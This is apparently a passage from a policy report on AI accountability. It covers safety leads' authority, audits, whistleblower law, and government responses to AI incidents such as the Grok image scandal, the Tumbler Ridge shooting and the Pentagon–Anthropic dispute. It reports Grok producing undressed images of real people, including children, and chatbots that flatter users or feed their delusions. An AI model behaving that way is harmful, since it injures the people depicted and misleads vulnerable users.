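None of the bills or laws defines empowerment, and auditors have no settled standard for judging it. They can examine how a company describes its safety lead's power, what resources it gives the lead, and what happened when the lead objected.

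An auditor would naturally start with the safety lead's written authority. At a lab whose framework gives the lead a say over releases, the auditor could ask who approves the lead's pay, who can dismiss them, and whether the release software will run without their approval. If any engineer with the right password can put a model online, the lead can't block a release. The auditor would also need the version of the policy that applied on the day of the release. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so different versions applied to a release in April and one in June.

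Resources are easier to measure, and a case at OpenAI shows why they matter. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of very powerful AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An auditor with the computing logs could have quickly compared the promised share with what the team received, before anyone resigned. Auditors can check staffing the same way, by comparing how many testers the safety lead asked for with how many the company hired.

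The record of objections takes more judgment to assess. If a safety lead reviewed twelve releases in a year and asked for no changes, the lab may be very careful or the lead may not be checking, and an auditor would have to read some of the underlying test reports to find out. A record that includes small failures can be reassuring, because somebody must have been keeping track to find them. According to AI Productivity, Anthropic admitted after the first year of its policy that it had completed some evaluations three days late and that its documentation procedures were unclear.

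Cases where an executive overruled the safety lead are the best evidence an auditor has, but they are also the hardest to interpret. If the chief executive never overrules the lead, the lead may have good judgment or may be too timid to object. An auditor can at least check whether each override has a written reason, whether the person who made it had the authority, and whether the board saw the lead's objection in the lead's own words. At TSB, the board received Carlos Abarca's reassurance but not the supplier's letter it was based on, and an auditor who compared the two would have noticed the difference.

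These audits would work better if the company didn't choose the auditor. Illinois forbids financial ties between the two and fees that depend on the result, but the developer still picks the firm and decides whether to hire it again. Anthropic's policy is stronger on this point because the trust can approve the reviewers. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028. A lab that did so would learn early whether its safety lead has in practice the authority that its policy describes.

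The audit could also give the lead's power some legal force. Illinois, like New York, can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model without the safety lead's approval, releasing one over the lead's refusal is a violation. Lawyers may therefore advise the company to promise less. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and publishes a separate compliance framework for California's law, so the officer's veto is enforceable in California only if it appears in the compliance framework. A company can also lawfully weaken a promise if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

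### China's filing and a British bill

China asks companies to name someone in charge of safety before any audit. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion must file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. In August 2023, new rules extended this duty to public generative AI services that can influence public opinion. The filing includes the name and contact details of a person responsible for algorithm security, a self-assessment of the algorithm and a description of the company's security organisation.

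The account of the organisation covers some of the same ground as the Illinois audit, but the company writes it and sends it directly to the state. The public registry lists the company, the algorithm and its purpose, but not the person named in the filing. The filing gives that person no power to stop a launch. China's Cybersecurity Law lets regulators fine the managers directly responsible when a company neglects its security duties, and having a name on file would make those managers easier to find.

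In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed a much broader requirement in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in November 2023. A clause headed "AI responsible officers" would require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an officer to ensure that it uses AI safely, ethically and without bias. Larger companies would also have to report the officer's name and activities in their annual strategic reports. The House of Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and it has not become law.

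The bill would have covered even a dental practice that uses an AI booking system, where a dentist serving as the officer would be unlikely to learn much about biological weapons. Most businesses would have given the title to their data protection officer or office manager. The bill's better idea was to publish who holds the job, because investors, customers and employees could then ask what that person had done during the year. A frontier lab could do this easily, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already announced their appointments.

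### Safety staff as sources for the state

Governments can also learn what safety staff know by protecting them when they speak up. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, California's SB 53 shields employees who assess or manage AI risks from retaliation. The Illinois text uses nearly the same definition, covering employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but the list does not include journalists.

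Such an employee is a source, not an official contact. The company doesn't choose them, the state doesn't know their names in advance, and they speak for themselves rather than for the company. A contact person passes on only what the company has decided to tell the state, and a worried tester would want to get around that restriction.

Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company shares the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those whom a report accuses. A junior tester can therefore reach the board without going through the safety lead. The safety lead could use the channel too, but a report containing facts that only they know would effectively identify them.

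The protection covers only employees who reasonably believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) or that the company has violated the act. A safety lead who complains only that the company halved the testing budget might not qualify on the first ground. If the company's framework promised that budget, the complaint would describe a violation and probably qualify on the second. That argument won't be available in Illinois until the framework requirement starts in 2028.

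The engrossed Illinois text sets no fine for retaliation and gives nobody a private right to sue, so a tester who lost their job would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. Its exemption of whistleblower reports from public records requests also cites the wrong section of the act, apparently because of a numbering error. If the final version keeps this error, a company might try to request a report about itself, although other exemptions would probably prevent its release.

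California offers stronger remedies, because an employee who wins in court can recover legal fees. Its attorney general must also start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of whistleblower reports in January 2027, which should give the first public evidence of whether safety staff make them. New York's amended act and the federal bill have no whistleblower section. The federal bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency rules, but it defines these as disclosures by a developer, so state protections for employees who report to the authorities would probably survive.

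OpenAI's past shows why a lab's safety staff might need legal protection to speak out. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign. Altman apologised, and the company dropped the condition. The Illinois text would forbid contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but the company could still ask staff not to criticise it in public.

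### Should the safety lead be answerable?

The argument for making the safety lead personally answerable is that this person knows which tests failed, which ones the team skipped, and how far the safeguards fell short of the plan. If the safety lead doesn't have to answer for anything, the chief executive can say that the experts seemed satisfied, and the experts can say that they only gave advice. The jury in Richard Scrushy's case had to decide what a chief executive knew about other people's accounting, but a safety lead who writes the assessment would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

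A safety lead may know less than the title suggests. In a large lab the lead reads summaries, and the engineer who noticed something strange may be four levels down. Britain's "reasonable steps" test handles this problem fairly well for bankers, because it covers what a manager should have known.

A more serious objection is that safety leads lack power. Fining OpenAI's head of preparedness for a dangerous release that others approved would create the kind of scapegoat Braithwaite described, and the executives who made the decision would be less likely to be punished than before. The evidence on banks' risk officers supports this objection, since creating the post did little good by itself and the officer's standing mattered more.

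A law could address this by making the lead responsible only for what the lead controls, namely whether the assessment is accurate and complete and whether serious doubts reached the people who decide. The executive who approves the release would answer for it. If the lead objected in writing and the executive went ahead, the objection would protect the lead. Some leads would then object to everything to protect themselves, but an auditor reading the log could spot this fairly quickly, because such objections tend to be vague and repetitive.

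The remaining worry is that personal liability could discourage safety leads from reporting mistakes, and it is harder to answer. Suppose a lead discovers in March that a test in January missed a dangerous capability. Reporting the miss would be embarrassing anyway, but liability would also make the report evidence against the lead, and some leads would quietly rerun the test and hope for a better result. Whistleblower laws don't solve this, because they protect employees from their employers, not from state penalties.

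The June 2024 version of SB 1047 protected developers that promptly reported an honest mistake. One possible remedy is a similar rule for individuals, which would let the lead in this example report the January error in March without risking a fine, if the error was honest. Legislators would have to put that protection in the same law as the penalty, since few safety leads would volunteer a mistake in the hope that a later amendment would protect them.

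## Chief executives and other people governments call in a crisis

When an AI company is in trouble, governments often bypass the contacts named in their laws. Early in 2026, officials in several countries had to decide whom to contact about a chatbot that undressed people in photographs, a mass shooter who had used ChatGPT, and a military contract that broke down over the permitted uses of Claude. They contacted a compliance officer, a former chief executive, safety staff, an Irish subsidiary and three serving chief executives. Only the Indian government wrote to an officer the company had been required to appoint under a technology law.

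### Five governments and one chatbot

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which users can call on in public posts on X, the social network he also controls. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed. Some of these people were children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were made with Grok and spread on X.

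| Government and date | Whom it addressed | Legal basis | What the company did | Latest public step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, 2 January | Chief compliance officer of X's Indian operation | Information Technology Act 2000 and the 2021 rules | Blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts | Officials told the press that X had accepted its mistake |
| UK (Ofcom), 5 January | X, and later its Irish company by name | Online Safety Act 2023 | Replied by the 9 January deadline | Investigation open, narrowed in October |
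| California, 16 January | xAI | State laws on public decency and deepfake pornography | Had limited image editing two days earlier | Demand to stop, alongside an investigation |
| European Commission, 26 January | X | Digital Services Act, articles 34 and 35 | Limits on image editing already announced | Investigation open |
| Paris prosecutors, 3 February | Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive | French criminal law | Musk did not attend | Investigating judges have the case |

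India was the quickest to write, and the state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) reported the IT ministry's letter the same day. The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology orders X to remove obscene content* (2026) says that a joint secretary signed the letter, which gave X 72 hours to report back and threatened consequences for the platform and its "responsible officers". The ministry also asked about the chief compliance officer's role and oversight, according to LexisNexis. The officer therefore had to explain their own performance as well as the company's, and so had good reason to reply quickly but less reason to be frank.

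Unnamed government sources told Storyboard18 about the blocked posts, the deleted accounts and the admission of a mistake. These officials have an interest in presenting the exchange as a success, and their account doesn't show whether the compliance officer made any of these decisions or only passed the letter to headquarters.

The British regulator, Ofcom, was nearly as fast. It contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain itself, and both X and xAI replied on time (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom has not made public whom it contacted. When someone requested the records two days later under the freedom of information law, Ofcom confirmed that it held them but refused to release them, because another statute forbids it to disclose what it learns about a business through its regulatory work (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

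Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and sent it binding demands for information the following week. Ofcom can require a company to name a responsible senior manager in its replies, but the public case page names only X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that provides the service.

Ofcom got a reply from xAI but had limited jurisdiction over it. In its February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate illegal images made with the stand-alone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act has a gap for chatbots that talk to a single user. It could pursue X, and it was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. X and xAI therefore had different legal duties over the same model, although they had the same owner.

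The slow part of Ofcom's work has produced at least one result that a call to Musk probably would not have. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) found that, in certain circumstances, pornographic posts behind an age gate stayed visible to accounts that had not proved their age. The fault was not directly related to the Grok scandal, and X fixed it at once when Ofcom raised it. In October Ofcom set aside the child-safety part of the case without reaching a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It promised another update before the end of the year.

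California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a cease and desist letter to xAI, the company that makes Grok, days after opening an investigation. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) dates the letter to 16 January. He demanded that xAI stop creating sexually explicit images of minors and of people who had not consented, according to Engadget's *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes*. He relied partly on a law against deepfake pornography that was two weeks old, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). Bonta acknowledged that xAI had already taken some steps. Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) reports that the company had announced limits on image editing for all Grok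 users late on Wednesday, two days before the letter.

The European Commission already had the name of X's head of compliance under the Digital Services Act, but it addressed its case to the company. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether X sent it a risk report beforehand. Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026) traces the duty to assess and reduce risks to articles 34 and 35 of the Act.

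X's compliance reports had given little warning. According to Vergnolle, a legal scholar who has studied them, X had published three yearly risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. Her article appeared on 3 December, when the Commission's investigation still had no outcome.

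Vergnolle also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A regulator who asked for Grok's safety lead that year would have reached someone with almost no staff and presumably little say over the product. The regulator would have needed to speak to whoever decided the team's size.

### The Paris summons

On 3 February, while police searched X's French offices, the Paris public prosecutor's office announced that it had invited Musk and Yaccarino to interviews on 20 April (Parquet de Paris, 2026). It invited them as the platform's de facto and legal managers at the time of the events. French law allows this because it can treat the person who actually runs a company as its manager, whatever the company's documents record.

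Yaccarino was chief executive of X from May 2023 to July 2025 (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk*), so she had left about half a year before the wave of pictures that digitally undressed people. But she was still in the post when prosecutors opened their investigation in January 2025, after a complaint about biased algorithms. They widened it when Grok produced posts that denied the Holocaust and sexual deepfakes. Musk did not have the title of chief executive after she took over, but hardly anyone doubted that he was in charge.

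The prosecutors described the interviews as "voluntary" and the process as constructive, saying the two executives could give their position and explain how X would comply with French law. They also called X employees as witnesses for the same week. It made sense to question both groups, because employees are more likely to know how Grok's filters worked and executives are more likely to know why the company launched it with those filters.

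Musk did not appear, Turki reported that day in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (2026). Prosecutors told AFP that an absence would not stop the investigation (*Elon Musk snubs Paris prosecutors' summons over X and Grok*, 2026). Petrequin's article cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US Justice Department had refused to assist the prosecutors and had accused France of using its courts to interfere with an American business.

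On 6 May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the stage at which French judges notify suspects that there is serious evidence against them. If the suspects stay away, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that Musk had dismissed the original accusations in July 2025 as "politically motivated". In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling, in a forthcoming book, for formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

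India gave X three days and the French prosecutors gave Musk 76, so the two approaches are hard to compare. India wanted posts taken down that week, while the prosecutors want to establish who is criminally responsible, which will still matter in several years. The summons came too late to have prompted xAI's limits on Grok undressing people. xAI announced those about three weeks earlier, after India's letter and Ofcom's deadline and during a public outcry. The outcry may have influenced xAI more than any of the letters did.

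### Tumbler Ridge and the missing police contact

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content, and that some employees had argued for telling the police. OpenAI decided that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so, which required a credible and imminent risk.

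The days after the shooting also showed how poorly OpenAI and the Canadian police were connected. According to the provincial government, OpenAI staff met one of its officials on 11 February, in a meeting arranged weeks earlier about opening an office in Canada, and did not mention the account. The next day the company asked its business-development contact in the province how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

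Canada had no law that made AI developers name someone to answer to government. A federal bill on AI had died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. So Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, demanded that OpenAI's senior safety staff come to Ottawa. They met him and other ministers on 24 February. Solomon said afterwards that he was disappointed because the company had brought no substantial new safety measures.

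He had asked for the people most likely to understand the decision of June 2025. It is less clear whether they could change the policy behind it, which may explain why the meeting achieved little. Two days after the meeting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent a letter setting out the company's commitments. OpenAI would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, refer more cases to them and get better at catching banned users who return. It clearly made the last promise because it had found that the shooter had opened a second account.

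In New York an official calls the company, whereas the promised Canadian contact would be someone at the police for the company to call. That would be useful, but it would not have helped in June 2025, when OpenAI could easily have called the Mounties and had decided not to. The change to the referral threshold is therefore likely to matter more than the contact. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the account.

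Sam Altman was the last to get involved. He spoke with Solomon and with David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, in early March, and apologised to the town in a letter in April. An apology from a compliance officer would have meant little to the families. On everything else, the policy vice president's letter was more useful because it gave ministers written commitments they could check.

### The Pentagon and Dario Amodei

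On the day OpenAI's staff were in Ottawa, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the Pentagon. Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. Hegseth wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could cancel the contract, use the Defense Production Act to compel the company, or label it a "supply chain risk", which would push military contractors to drop it. Amodei refused in a public statement on Thursday. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. Anthropic sued five days later, and on 26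 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to pause a separate version of the label.

A chief executive was the right person to handle this dispute because it was about what Anthropic was willing to sell, and nobody below Amodei could have conceded the point or accepted such serious consequences for refusing. The Responsible Scaling Officer had no obvious role, because that job concerns what models can do, and the disagreement was over what a customer was allowed to do with them. A contact person of the New York kind could have done little more than pass on messages.

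But the talks also became personal quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled much of the negotiation, publicly called Amodei a liar, and Amodei had to apologise for the tone of a leaked internal message. A chief executive and a cabinet secretary who have both taken public positions find it much harder to retreat than two lawyers who have insulted each other in private while arguing about contract wording.

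When the dispute reached the court, the judge needed facts from other staff who had dealt with the details. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, had attended the February meeting and gave a sworn account of the negotiations. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran its public-sector business, explained what access the company had to Claude after delivery, in answer to the government's claim that it might interfere with the model during military operations. Both points were central to whether Anthropic was a risk at all.

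### Ceremonies and routine work

Governments also ask for chief executives when nothing has gone wrong. The White House wanted them at the signing of its order on frontier AI, which relies on voluntary testing and which the president signed on 2 June 2026. Such events do not always need them, however. When the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, and Microsoft and Google also sent executives ranked below chief executive. The commitments were weak because they were voluntary, not because of who attended.

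Specialists do the testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department and since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The chief executive gives permission, but testers also need working accounts, documentation and an engineer who answers messages, which other staff provide.

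In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions, and asked for commitments by mid-January. The letter falls somewhere between a crisis and routine supervision. Its list of safeguards seems to have included making named executives accountable for such outputs. If so, the attorneys general were asking for something close to Britain's rules for bankers, but without a statute. A company that agreed would probably choose the executive itself, and nobody could fine that executive for failing. State lawyers would still have a named person to contact the next time a chatbot persuaded a user to do something dangerous.

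### Why officials ask for the chief executive

The chief executive is often the only person at a company whose name ministers already know. Solomon had no register to consult, but a government can invite a chief executive to talk even without an AI law. Where the law does provide a contact, the chief executive is a useful fallback if that contact can't be reached outside working hours.

Authority is the better reason to call a chief executive. A chief executive can usually withdraw a feature, move engineers to a problem or change a policy on the same day, subject to the board. Contact persons have to ask others to do these things, and compliance officers often have to persuade them. Authority mattered most in the Pentagon dispute, where the question was whether Anthropic would agree. In the Canadian case, ministers needed somebody who could change the rule on calling the police, and the company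 put that change in writing two days after the meeting.

Publicity also helps the government, at least at first. Summoning a chief executive such as Altman attracts press coverage that an email to the company's regulatory affairs staff would not, and a company with a product to sell may act to end that coverage. The publicity appeals to ministers too, and a summons can take the place of a rule that would have been harder to write. Musk's case also shows that a public summons can have little effect on someone who doesn't mind the attention.

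### What a call to the top leaves out

The most obvious thing a government loses by calling the chief executive is technical detail. A chief executive can promise that Grok will stop undressing people in images, but is unlikely to know that an age gate fails for certain unverified accounts. Ofcom learned that from evidence it gathered under its formal powers. A chief executive would also have to ask someone else to answer New York's questions about an escaped model, and the answer would pass through one more person with a reason to soften it.

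Relying on chief executives also weakens continuity. Yaccarino left X while the French investigation was under way. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, and a minister who had an understanding with him would not have known that week whether it still held. New York's list of three contacts could remain usable through a similar upheaval.

Calls between powerful people also leave a poor record. If Altman assures a minister by telephone that OpenAI will be more careful, the two may remember the conversation differently, and the minister's successor will not have heard it. O'Leary's letter and Ofcom's formal demands for information left better records. The British public cannot read the exchange with Ofcom, but the regulator can compare this year's answer with last year's.

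Limited access to chief executives is the drawback that officials in large countries are least likely to notice. A chief executive has time for only a few governments and decides which ones. The US defense secretary met Amodei in person, and Canadian ministers spoke to Altman by video about three weeks after the shooting. French prosecutors have not got Musk to speak to them at all, even though they can use criminal law. A government with less influence than France would be unwise to depend on a chief executive's personal attention. It would do better with a legal right to an answer from a named officer, as India has, and the protections that India's rules lack.

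The two kinds of contact are compatible. A law could require the named contact to be able to reach the chief executive, or a deputy with the same authority, within a few hours. When a chief executive makes a promise, the government could ask for it in writing within a few days, with the name of the person who will carry it out. Solomon got something close to this by pressing for it, though a minister might not succeed when the public is less angry.

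### Does founder control strengthen the case?

At some AI companies the chief executive also controls the shareholders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk's power over X and xAI does not depend on his title at either. Such a person should be an ideal contact for government, because a board is unlikely to reverse their promises, they will probably still be there in five years, and a single call reaches every company in the group. British law let Ofcom investigate X over the images but not xAI, which makes Grok, whereas a promise from Musk could have covered both companies.

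Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, can promise a government that the company will withhold a model, but he cannot guarantee a release, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt it. A government that wants to know whether OpenAI will launch something dangerous should therefore also talk to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who does not work for Altman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control his board either.

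Founder control strengthens the case for calling the chief executive when the government wants a decision, but the Grok affair suggests it weakens that case when the government wants an account of what happened. Nobody at X could make Musk go to Paris. In a company with an independent board, directors might have worried about the warrant, the French market and their own reputations, and told the chief executive to go. Where the founder controls the votes, directors who disagree can resign, but that would not get prosecutors their interview.

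The French approach fits such companies better than a rule that looks only at titles. Prosecutors summoned the de facto manager along with the legal one, which avoided a dispute over whether Musk was formally in charge. They also called employees as witnesses in the same week, so they did not depend on him for the facts. Compliance rules in other countries could likewise attach personal duties to whoever decides on a release in practice, even if the company has named someone else on the form.

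## What the named role shows about the thing being regulated

French prosecutors treated Elon Musk as X's manager because of what he did there, regardless of his title. Laws can be read the same way. A title such as "point of contact" is a poor guide to what a government wants to control, but four questions about the person's duties usually narrow it down.

- What triggers the duty? It may be a company's size, a model, a shipment or a public report.
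- What document does the person hold or sign?
- What act can the person refuse?
- Who loses what if the person fails?

With the empowered official at an arms exporter, it is clearer than with other roles what is being regulated. A planned export triggers the duty, the official signs the licence application or refuses to, and the penalties are for unlawful exports. All three concern the shipment, so the shipment is plainly what is regulated.

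| Role | Trigger | Document | What the person can refuse | Who loses what | Regulated object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's contact | The company has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations and has over $500 million in revenue | Appears in the company's disclosure statement | Nothing | The company, $1,000 a day for a missing statement | The company |
| Sarbanes-Oxley signatory | A listed company files a quarterly or annual report | Signs two certificates | Their own signature | The signer, up to 20 years in prison for a wilful falsehood | The public statement |
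| UK senior manager | The person takes a senior post at a financial firm | Statement of responsibilities | Whatever the firm lets them refuse | The manager, a fine or a ban; the firm can also pay | The way the company is run |
| Empowered official | A company wants to export military goods or data | Signs the licence application | Their signature, after investigating | The company, and individuals who break the law wilfully | The hardware or data crossing the border |
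| EU authorised representative | A foreign provider puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Mandate and a copy of the model's documentation | To continue as representative | The provider, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The model |
| Lab safety lead | The lab's own policy, usually when a model nears a danger threshold | Risk assessment | A release at Anthropic; nothing at OpenAI | Nobody, under most laws | The model's capabilities |

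The EU representative's answers conflict on whether the model or the company is being regulated. A model triggers the appointment and the file is about the model, but the representative's resignation does not take the model off the market, and any fine falls on the company. No law in the table creates the safety lead's job, so that row shows what a lab, rather than a government, has chosen to control.

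### New York counts operations, then registers a company

New York starts with the model, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) depends less on the model when it defines a frontier developer, because it includes a company that has begun training and "intends to use" that much computing. A lab that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and abandons it at 2 × 10^25 has arguably become a frontier developer without ever having a frontier model. The last test, which identifies large developers, is financial.

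Registration covers the company far more than its models. The form in section 1428 must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The section does not require the number of models, their names, the computing each one used or where the company keeps the weights, though the state's AI office could add such questions. A model affects the filing only if its ownership changes, in which case the developer must renew its statement.

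Requiring an AI lab to name only a contact person is a little like requiring owners of lorries above a certain weight to register with the state, but asking only for their addresses.

Other parts of the act deal with models, such as the requirement that developers publish reports on new ones. Someone who judged the act by its contact person would conclude that it regulates companies and miss much of what it covers.

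### Should a law cover the developer or the model?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that rules on frontier AI should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever the properties of a particular model. Its sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

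The first objection is to using training compute as a stand-in for danger. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that "thinks" before it answers and does better when given more computing power to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used too little computing power in training for SB 1047 to cover it. A law that counts only training operations misses ability that comes from computing at the time of use.

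The computing used to train a model is also hard to count. A law must specify whether to include the computing used to generate training text with other models, and whether to count repeated work twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved point. Two states with the same 10^26 threshold could set different rules, so a model could be a frontier model in only one of them. A compute lead who had to certify the total would first need to know which rules applied.

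The more basic argument is that some risks do not come from any single model. A lab might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee. Or it might have one model that can act on its own but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Neither may be alarming alone, but the lab would create a new risk by connecting them.

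A law could define frontier models by what they can do instead of by compute. A U.S. Senate (2026) text on testing before release, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in July, covers models that show, or that someone could modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. This seems closer to what legislators care about, but Ball and Ramakrishnan had already objected that such a trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Government testing would reduce the problem, though officials would still have to decide which models to test.

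Their own proposal has weaknesses too. A company could spread its research budget among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that such tricks are familiar to courts and bank regulators and would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate companies well behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to them.

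Other researchers still see a use for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, not as a measure of risk that should determine what a developer must do. The o1-mini example is less damaging to this use, since a filter can miss some cases and still be useful. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds simple but imprecise and examines ways around them, including fine-tuning and using more compute when a model is run. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's act closed one such gap by covering distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output, until the March 2026 amendments removed them.

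A month before the Carnegie paper, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that thresholds based on the company may catch large firms that are only exploring AI. They also advised against thresholds based on compute alone. Their first warning applies better to a test of revenue or staff numbers than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. The clause would not cover a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a small AI team.

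The venture capital firm a16z prefers a revenue test for deciding which companies to regulate. It argues that start-ups and large companies both try to train good models, and that only revenue shows which of them can afford the paperwork. The firm invests in start-ups, so it would gain from this rule. The test would also miss a well-funded lab that has nothing to sell yet.

The federal FRONTIER bill uses all three measures. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents regardless of revenue, whereas the June draft set a minimum. A lab that spends $400 million a year would reach the $1 billion spending threshold for the heavier duties in its third year but would never meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test. The House text lets officials raise these thresholds, which would keep ordinary models out as computing gets cheaper, but not lower them to cover a small, efficient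 and dangerous model.

Each view of what is being regulated suggests a different person. If it is the company, the natural choice is an executive with a standing duty to oversee everything the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one possible requirement, without endorsing it, and a British senior manager would also fit. If it is the model, the person should sign for each model before release. A safety lead could do this, much as someone signs the EU declaration for a high-risk system. If it is the use of AI, the person works for the customer, like a recruiter who can overrule hiring software.

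The choice of role matters when a lab connects two models. A safety lead who signs for each model separately could honestly approve both, and nobody would have signed for the combination. A chief risk officer would be answerable for the combination, but also for so much else that a single bad test result may never reach them. A law could name both people. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to exclude rules on models altogether, and they call a model trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. New York has roughly that structure but names neither person.

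### Copied text, agency habits and bargains

So far this assumes that drafters choose a role to suit the thing they want to control. They may have had other reasons.

The contact clause shows clear signs of copying. The New York State Senate text requires disclosure of past shareholders of "such owner or its predecessors", although the act regulates developers and does not define an owner. It also fines anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but does not define that term either. The Illinois General Assembly repeated both oddities in the final version of its act. The federal drafters changed "owner" to "developer" and deleted "large", but kept the 5% and 50% ownership tests, the five-year look-back and the three ranked contacts. The word "owner" suggests that New York adapted the clause from a registration law for some other kind of business.

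Illinois and the federal drafters adjusted details such as the renewal period but kept the main contact's job as New York had written it. They seem to have given that job little further thought.

Some of the copying was deliberate. According to Capitol News Illinois, signing the Illinois act furthered a push for a national framework led by the states instead of Washington. Eden reports that Governor Hochul wanted New York's revenue test to match California's for a similar reason. Companies also benefit when they can fill in nearly the same form everywhere.

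The habits of the agency in charge explain less. The same contact clause appears in measures overseen by an emergency management agency in Illinois, a financial regulator in New York and, under the federal bill, the Commerce Department, but not in the one overseen by California's emergency agency.

Habit may still explain where the clause came from. The first version of New York's act sent reports to the state's homeland security division and required no registration. The amendment that moved the work to the Department of Financial Services added registration, along with lists of owners and charges to cover the regulator's costs, which are familiar to a department that supervises banks. But New York did not adopt the department's cybersecurity form, which the top executive and the security chief sign, as it probably would have if it had only been following habit.

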